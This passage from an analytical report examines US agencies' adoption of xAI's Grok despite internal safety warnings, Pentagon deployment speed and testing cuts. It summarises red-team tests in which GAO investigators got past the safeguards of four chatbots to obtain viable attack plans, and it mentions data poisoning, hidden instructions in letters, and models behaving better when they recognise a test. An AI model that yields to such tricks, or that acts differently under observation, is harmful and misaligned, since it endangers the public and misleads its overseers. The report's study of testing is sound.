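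The result without safeguards therefore shows how much the model's safety depends on the filter. This matters most to agencies that connect a model to their own software, because they may get a version with fewer safeguards and have to build their own. The instructions and software around a model can also make it behave worse, as Grok's system prompt apparently did in 2025.

The GSA report does not necessarily contradict the agency's decision in September. If the safety team's guidelines required filters, Grok 4 could have been acceptable with them even if it was unsafe on its own. GSA would then have needed to tell every buyer that the filters were required. It did not mention any such requirement when it announced the agreement, although it may have done so in private guidance.

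Meanwhile, according to people familiar with the matter, GSA staff were told to put xAI's logo on USAi even though Grok was still unavailable there, largely because of safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal confirmed that the site displayed the logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. An official who saw the logo could reasonably have assumed that Grok had passed the tests for admission.

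Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency rigorously evaluated frontier models, including xAI's. He said GSA had followed its procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule", probably meaning the purchasing schedule rather than a timetable. In his statement, he did not dispute the report's findings or explain why a model could be safe enough to sell to agencies but not to offer on GSA's own test site.

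### Which version did each reviewer test?

The public record leaves large gaps in the match between what reviewers tested and what staff used:

| Review or deployment | Version | Known safeguards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review, November 2024 | Not named, but probably older than Grok 3 | Unknown | Unnamed people |
| GSA test, by September 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | GSA's usual method includes no system prompt, a normal one and a hostile one | Unnamed official, and an earlier interview about the method |
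| GSA report, by February 2026 | Not named | "Unguarded configurations" | Newspaper's quotation from the report |
| Military use in Maven, by June 2026 | "Grok Gov Model" | Unknown | Sworn statement |
| GenAI.mil, August 2026 | Grok for Government | Hosting approved at Impact Level 5 | Pentagon announcement |

The Pentagon described the Grok Gov Model as one of several "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. A derivative might be the commercial model with extra training to refuse more or fewer dangerous requests, or with a different system prompt. None of the known reviews clearly covered the Grok Gov Model, so neither those reviews nor GSA's approval of Grok 4 can establish whether it was safe.

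One of the reported concerns would be harder to fix with a filter. People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting said that in recent tests, it had been more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or biased material in the data a model relies on. An enemy might publish hundreds of pages that misidentify a type of ship. A filter that searches for abuse or bomb-making instructions would let through an answer that repeats the mistake, because the answer would look ordinary.

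### Grok enters classified systems

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in mid-February 2026. In memos sent up the chain of command, his team had highlighted Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government ethics standards. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. Johnson did not confirm this, but pointed The Wall Street Journal to a post in which he praised his team and wrote that they had been "continually faced with impossible situations".

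Johnson's departure mattered for testing as well as policy. According to his National Cryptologic Foundation biography, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, his division led the Pentagon's red-teaming of frontier AI. The people best placed to check whether xAI had fixed the problems lost their chief just as the Pentagon was preparing to rely on Grok more heavily.

An unnamed defence official confirmed to Axios on 23 February, about ten days after Johnson left, that xAI had signed the classified agreement. Axios had already reported that the company accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic was refusing. Defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance" across everything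 the Pentagon needed.

Officials did see one use for Grok. People familiar with the discussions said it was good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. This is plausible, and the ability may come from the same trait that worried GSA. A model that readily adopts an enemy's point of view makes a better opponent than one that keeps refusing to plan an attack. An agency could sensibly approve Grok for war games on an isolated system and still keep it away from intelligence reports.

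Asked about the warnings, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil. He did not say whether anyone had addressed the warnings. Musk and xAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal, and xAI did not respond to Axios.

In June the public learned that the military was using Grok for much more than war games. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) quotes him saying that Grok supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" through Maven, the Pentagon's system for combining and analysing military data. Stanley also wrote that US forces had struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and praised the efficiency that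 the Grok Gov Model made possible.

It is unclear how much Grok contributed to those strikes. C4ISRNet and Common Dreams say the model helped carry them out, but Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* applies Stanley's figure to Maven as a whole and notes that Maven originally ran on Claude. The war began in late February, days after news broke that xAI had signed. Either the Pentagon connected Grok to a targeting system very quickly, which would have left little time for testing, or Grok did little of the work in those first four days. Stanley did not explain how operators had used it. He was also trying to persuade a judge not to cut off xAI's power supply, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

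The Justice Department made a similar argument in the same case, claiming that Grok was one of just three models suitable for "mission-critical operations" on Secret and Top Secret networks (E&E News, *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*). The claim may mean only that three suppliers had the necessary approvals and agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

Ordinary staff had to wait longer for Grok. In January 2026 Hegseth said it would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It arrived on 31 August. ChatGPT also arrived late, on the same day, so a technical or administrative delay affecting both products is at least as likely an explanation as the Pentagon using those seven months to make xAI fix its safeguards.

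The Department of War described the product as "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use" but did not mention any test of the model's answers. A department official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was moving at "wartime speed". xAI and SpaceX did not comment.

### Senator Warren's questions

On 15 March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, sent Hegseth ten questions about the classified agreement. Warren (2026) asked for a copy of it, the Pentagon's communications with xAI and Musk, and details of the safeguards against leaks and data poisoning. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to address the concerns that the NSA, GSA and Johnson had raised. Her last question was whether the Pentagon had put Grok through test and evaluation, "as is typical" when it buys other equipment, and what the tests were.

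Warren asked for answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as possible. No reply appears to have become public. Stanley's court statement did answer part of one question, whether the Pentagon planned to use Grok in critical operational systems. Warren had also asked what would prevent Grok from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions, which the published accounts of his statement don't cover.

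Warren relied mostly on news reports, so her letter does not independently confirm the NSA's findings. It does show that a senator with oversight duties wanted to know about the testing. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) notes that she had already objected in September 2025 to xAI's $200 million contract.

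Approvals for official systems don't cover every way senior officials use chatbots. In October 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) asked President Trump about reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, including about how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president. They told him that any such conversations about official business were government records. The version of Grok he reportedly used is not known.

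### The call for suspension

In August 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, organized letters urging the White House budget office to stop federal use of Grok. After the October letter, Branch (2025) argued in *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* that GSA's decision broke the government's own rules on safety and neutrality. More than 30 organizations signed the February letter. By then, according to research that Warren cites, Grok had generated huge numbers of sexualized images, including an estimated 23,000 of children.

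Branch makes the group's fullest argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*. He argues that agencies have to reconsider an approval when new evidence undermines it, and that they could pause Grok for a full review without a new law. A pause would not imply that xAI had done anything wrong, and agencies could lift it once the company showed that its controls worked. When the reports of internal warnings appeared, Public Citizen accused the administration, in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, of letting political favouritism replace independent testing.

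Branch argues persuasively that a review is needed, but it is less clear that agencies must stop every use of Grok in the meantime. Vought's order to discontinue AI that doesn't comply applies to high-impact uses, so a clerk could use Grok to tidy up meeting notes without violating the order. The images also came from consumer products with an image generator, which an agency might not have bought. Branch would answer that the images show how xAI manages known risks, and that is a fair reason to demand more evidence from the company.

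He is less convincing when he dismisses comparisons with other models. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. If agencies had to suspend every model whose safeguards people could get around, they would lose all four. To justify singling out Grok, the government needs results showing that Grok fails more often or more seriously than the others under the same conditions. The NSA and GSA may have such results, which is a good reason to publish at least a summary.

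### Why didn't the warnings stop the deployment?

The warnings may have been wrong, or right about versions that xAI had since improved. The NSA's review was more than a year old when the Pentagon signed the classified agreement, and GSA's report concerned configurations without safeguards. But neither Gruenbaum nor Parnell made this argument, although it would have been the easiest way to reassure the public. Several teams also reportedly raised concerns about at least two generations of the model, from the Biden years into 2026. These concerns would be stronger evidence if more of them had become public through separate sources.

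Alternatively, officials may have believed the warnings and accepted the risk. The Pentagon was about to lose its only model for classified work, and few suppliers were willing to accept its terms. A commander might reasonably prefer a flawed model to none for some tasks. But to accept a risk properly, an identifiable official must read the findings, limit the use accordingly and sign a record of the decision. Gruenbaum's reply suggests that GSA at least considered its staff's concerns before it kept Grok on sale. The Pentagon could have a classified record of this kind, but officials have not said that it does.

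It is also possible that nobody who could stop the deployment had to respond to the findings. GSA's safety team could apparently help keep Grok off USAi, at least until February 2026, but not off the purchasing schedule. Johnson's staff could send memos to their superiors but apparently could not block an agreement. The White House's science adviser had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh", but an article in Lawfare noted that the administration had not acted on this.

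The evidence suggests that GSA accepted the risk, since it kept Grok off its own site while continuing to sell it to others. The findings most likely did not bind the Pentagon, whose replies mention neither a retest nor any limits on use. Two of the documents that Warren requested could change the judgement about the Pentagon. A test of the Grok Gov Model from before its use in Maven would show that the Pentagon had checked the version it deployed, and a written response to the NSA's concerns would show that someone had considered them.

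## Do the checks prevent enough harm to justify the delay?

The Pentagon took Grok into classified use under a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this strategy in a memorandum to senior leaders on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to make the latest models available to staff within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

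### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that models improve so quickly that the department can't work with ones that are "months or years old". This is partly an argument about safety, because if a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, staff have to deal with the extra mistakes until the new one is approved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

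Hegseth also wants the military to learn by using the models, with feedback "within days not years". Testers can't think of everything that three million people will ask. The Pentagon has the users to learn from, since GenAI.mil had more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, September 2026).

Delay may also help rivals. Graham quotes the Pentagon's top AI officer, who responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argue that customers who can't count on access to American models may avoid building important work around them, which gives China an opening. They add that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to turn to a Chinese model during the attack because an American model's refusals got in the way.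 But their complaint is about uncertainty, and a check with a fixed deadline would cause much less of it than one with no end date.

Slow approval can also push staff towards tools that nobody has checked. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's former AI centre, was sure in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using commercial models against the rules. He told DefenseScoop, in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that he supported experiments, but that operational use required confidence in the model based on both company and government tests.

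Hegseth's memo goes further than Shanahan would. It lists authorizations to operate (ATOs) and "test and evaluation" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Some of this is sensible. If one part of the Pentagon accepts another's ATO, staff get the tool sooner and nobody has to repeat the security review. But the memo measures success by speed of deployment, usage and "mission impact". None of these measures explicitly counts mistakes, so a project could look successful while its error rate rose.

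### How long do approvals take?

The public record contains a few waiting times, which measure different things:

| Product | Wait measured from | Until | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of Microsoft's work on it | Microsoft's Top Secret government cloud | 18 months |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Joining FedRAMP's priority list | First certification | About 4 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announced partnership | Launch | Nearly 7 months |
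| GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's civilian government product | Public release | First federal customers | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 on GenAI.mil | Public release | Not yet available on 31 August 2026 | More than 53 days |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), which calls the 30-day target a sharp break with that period. The Pentagon missed the target with GPT-5.6, which was due by 8 August, 30 days after its release. When ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, staff got an older model.

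It is hard to say how much of any wait was due to testing. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was approved for GenAI.mil after months of security testing. But in June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) had given a launch date about two months earlier than the actual one. Testers may have found a problem, or the engineers connecting the product may have run late. Critics and defenders of testing could therefore both cite the seven-month wait as evidence.

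The one-day wait for GPT-5.6 suggests that the first approval of a service takes most of the time. Once a service is certified, it can add a new model almost immediately because no outsider has to review the model first. Thirty days would then be long enough for a useful check. The benefits office could run the model on its 500 closed cases on the first afternoon, spend a week reading the new mistakes, and give a red team the next two weeks. A month would be too short to approve a new supplier or test an untried use.

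Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of what a month's delay costs an agency, but a rough calculation shows what it would depend on. A check is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* × *T* > *D* × *B* + *C*

where *p* is the chance that it catches a serious fault, *H* is the harm the fault would do each month, and *T* is how many months it would otherwise go unnoticed. On the other side, *D* is the delay in months, *B* is the monthly benefit of the chatbot, and *C* is the cost of the check itself.

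Suppose the chatbot saves ten minutes on each of the office's 10,000 monthly letters. At $40 an hour, that is worth about $67,000 a month. A $10,000 check has a one in ten chance of catching a fault that would put a wrong deadline in 200 letters a month for six months, at an average cost to claimants of $500 a letter, so it prevents $60,000 of expected harm. Including the savings lost to delay, the check costs about $25,000 if it delays the launch by a week, which is clearly worth it, but about $77,000 if it delays the launch by a month, which isn't.

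The $500 figure is the least reliable of these numbers, because most people who get a wrong deadline lose nothing, but a few lose their homes. Doubling it would justify even the month's delay. Still, an agency usually has more control over the length of a check than over anything else in the calculation. For example, it can prepare the test cases while it negotiates the contract, so that reviewers aren't waiting for them when the model arrives.

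### Khlaaf's case for independent assessment

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued for caution after the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier developers in July 2025. She told DefenseScoop that an independent assessment of a company's claims has "always been an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems". She said proper testing and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than the Pentagon had spent on these contracts. Based on published results, she thought the models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military work.

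A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the department would assess the models' risks while it built prototypes. That is a fair answer about the contracts, since signing one doesn't deploy a model, and Khlaaf accepts that some experimental projects may not need a full assessment. But she also argues that experiments carry their own risks. For instance, if the Pentagon trains a model further on sensitive files, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from its answers.

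Her best point is that small errors in routine office work, which advocates of speed tend to treat as safe, can build up and eventually reach intelligence reports or decisions. Suppose a chatbot summarizes maintenance records and occasionally leaves out a fault. A planner who never used the chatbot may later count on an aircraft that can't fly.

Older military testing practices don't fully suit AI, because an aircraft's design stays much the same for years, while a chatbot's model may be replaced after six months. But Khlaaf mainly demands that someone other than the seller do the checking, and an independent team with a good set of test cases could do that in weeks.

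### Cuts to the Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon has meanwhile made cuts to the office that oversees testing of weapons in realistic conditions with the people who will use them. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) and the House recount this history and ask Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The office exists largely because earlier tests had failed to predict what happened in the field.

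Hegseth ordered the reorganization in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems. He expected the reorganization to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would rather buy some equipment that performs poorly than leave troops without equipment they need.

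The size of the cut depends on what is counted. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 per cent. The number of people actually in post, including military staff, was due to fall from 94 to 46, or by about half. The office also went from overseeing 265 programmes to 173, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had about two programmes for each authorized civilian post before the cuts and nearly six afterwards.

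The replacements for the lost staff were fairly limited. The office gained a cyber unit and a space unit but lost the directorate that covered emerging technologies. Officers who assess individual programmes also took on the senior deputies' duties. Outside analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses had managed the office's test data, and when Hegseth ended their support, staff lost access to the data for about two months.

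*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Some programmes had left the list for ordinary reasons, such as having finished their tests. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it didn't identify one that had. Because the testing office oversees weapons, the cuts matter little for a chatbot that fills in travel forms, but they could matter a great deal for AI inside a targeting system.

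The Pentagon is short of AI safety specialists too. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of ten authorized responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026, the month the specialists' chief, Matthew Johnson, left. That figure comes from GAO's October review, *Artificial Intelligence*, which notes that the Pentagon's own 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because staff are quicker to use tools they trust.

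These shortages weaken Hegseth's argument about learning through use. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor what the AI produced, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten hand-picked projects can't show how common this uncertainty is among the 378 the Pentagon reported. But a department that doesn't monitor a system's output will learn mostly from failures large enough to notice without monitoring.

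### GAO's test of four chatbots

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report released on 18 November, describes a test that the agency ran on AI companies in spring 2026. Investigators secretly tried to get help with planning attacks from the four most used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They chose one scenario that would cause mass casualties and another that would cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each.

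Each of the four chatbots at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past the safeguards every time with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO judged the plans viable after doing its own research and surveillance and consulting experts. It didn't reveal which chatbot had produced which plan.

The safeguards failed on all four chatbots, but ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that investigators ran the experiment only once with each. If all four had the same chance of failing, that chance could be as low as 47 per cent and still produce four failures one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test is good evidence that determined users can often defeat these safeguards, but it can't show which chatbot is safest. GAO also found that the information wasn't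 new, and that the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. A second team using only a search engine would have given a firmer figure for the time saved.

The developers told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic said that it layers its protections because it assumes any one of them can fail, and it disputed the comparison between models. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives said that the model had given harmless answers to about a third, refused another third, and steered the rest towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that his team had still got what it was after.

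The company and Walsh could both be right. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 per cent of harmful prompts and attempts are independent. Someone who sends 300 harmful prompts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A developer can sound safe by reporting the share of prompts it blocks, even if a patient attacker nearly always succeeds. An agency should ask how often a skilled person fails to get through after a full day of trying.

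A larger test did find differences between products. For an investigation published in March 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-olds and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that eight of the ten helped, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time. The test collected more than 700 responses, about 70 per chatbot, so differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Perplexity's government product later received FedRAMP's first full Class C certification. That product may have stronger safeguards than the consumer version, but a buyer couldn't tell from a security certification whether it does.

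### Does a test predict what happens in use?

A pilot can show how well a system will handle ordinary questions after wider release. Britain's GOV.UK Chat performed as well in its first seven weeks of open use as it had in its pilot. The product was the same, and the new users presumably asked questions similar to those of the pilot users.

Test results predict a system's behaviour less well as conditions differ more from the test. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study of auditors' access, a lie detector that was almost perfect on familiar kinds of lie did far worse on new ones. GAO's result also suggests this. The four developers all say they test their systems continually, yet people they hadn't invited got through with well-known tricks. GAO's experiment doesn't show whether the companies' tests missed the weakness or the companies knew about it and released the products anyway. Some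 models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, according to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may behave better in tests than in use.

An agency can make a test more realistic by giving its caseworkers their usual workload, as well as using real case files and the final system prompt.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Some harms are so easy to find that no serious case for speed covers skipping the test. Others are almost impossible to find in advance. If a reviewer needs three minutes to check an answer, the benefits office faces something like this:

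| Problem | What it would take to find it |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in 2 per cent of letters | 500 closed cases, or 25 hours of review |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a claimant's letter | A few dozen planted letters |
| Revealing private data once in 100,000 answers | 300,000 clean answers to rule it out, or 15,000 hours of review |
| Caseworkers who gradually stop checking drafts | Months of real work |
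| Small errors that build up across several offices | Tracing records from one office to the next |

The 300,000 comes from the 3/*n* rule. Fifteen thousand hours is more than eight years of one person's work, although software could search for some kinds of leak much faster.

Keeping a chatbot in a small pilot for an extra six months would do very little about the problems in the table's lower rows, because twenty caseworkers won't produce 300,000 answers in that time or show how errors spread between offices. The office would do better to finish the cheap tests quickly, open the chatbot to more people and spend the money on monitoring. Hegseth is right here that an organization learns more from use than from waiting.

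His argument fails where a single mistake is fatal or permanent. If a targeting system misidentifies a building once in 100,000 times, no affordable test will find the fault beforehand, and people will die if it is discovered through use. Slower approval wouldn't solve this either. It is safer to keep the model out of that decision, or to require a person to identify the target from separate evidence.

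### What data would settle the dispute?

Neither side currently has good figures. Reported uses of AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But a later GAO review found that agencies don't systematically record what they learn when they buy AI, which makes it harder for them to improve their tests, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The Pentagon has also removed some evidence about testing in general. The weapons testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from members of Congress.

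The most useful figure would be the rate of incidents with and without a gate. Comparing the months before and after an agency introduces a gate could mislead, because a gate usually comes with better reporting, so recorded incidents might rise even as real ones fell. The model and its users would probably have changed as well.

For a fairer comparison, an agency could randomly assign half its offices to get each new model on its release day and the other half to get it only after it passed a 30-day check. Reviewers who didn't know which office a document came from would count the mistakes in each group's work. The agency would also record how much time the model saved, how often staff used unapproved tools while they waited, and what faults the check found. It should limit the experiment to work where mistakes are easy to correct.

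Reviewers would need to read about 2,300 documents from each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A large benefits agency could manage that in a few months. Showing that a check had halved the rate of a much rarer fault, one that occurs once in 100,000 answers, would take about 4.7 million answers from each group and software that could recognize the fault automatically. Very few organizations have enough users to generate that many answers, but the Pentagon does. If 2 million people each sent GenAI.mil one prompt a week, there would be enough answers for both groups in about five weeks.
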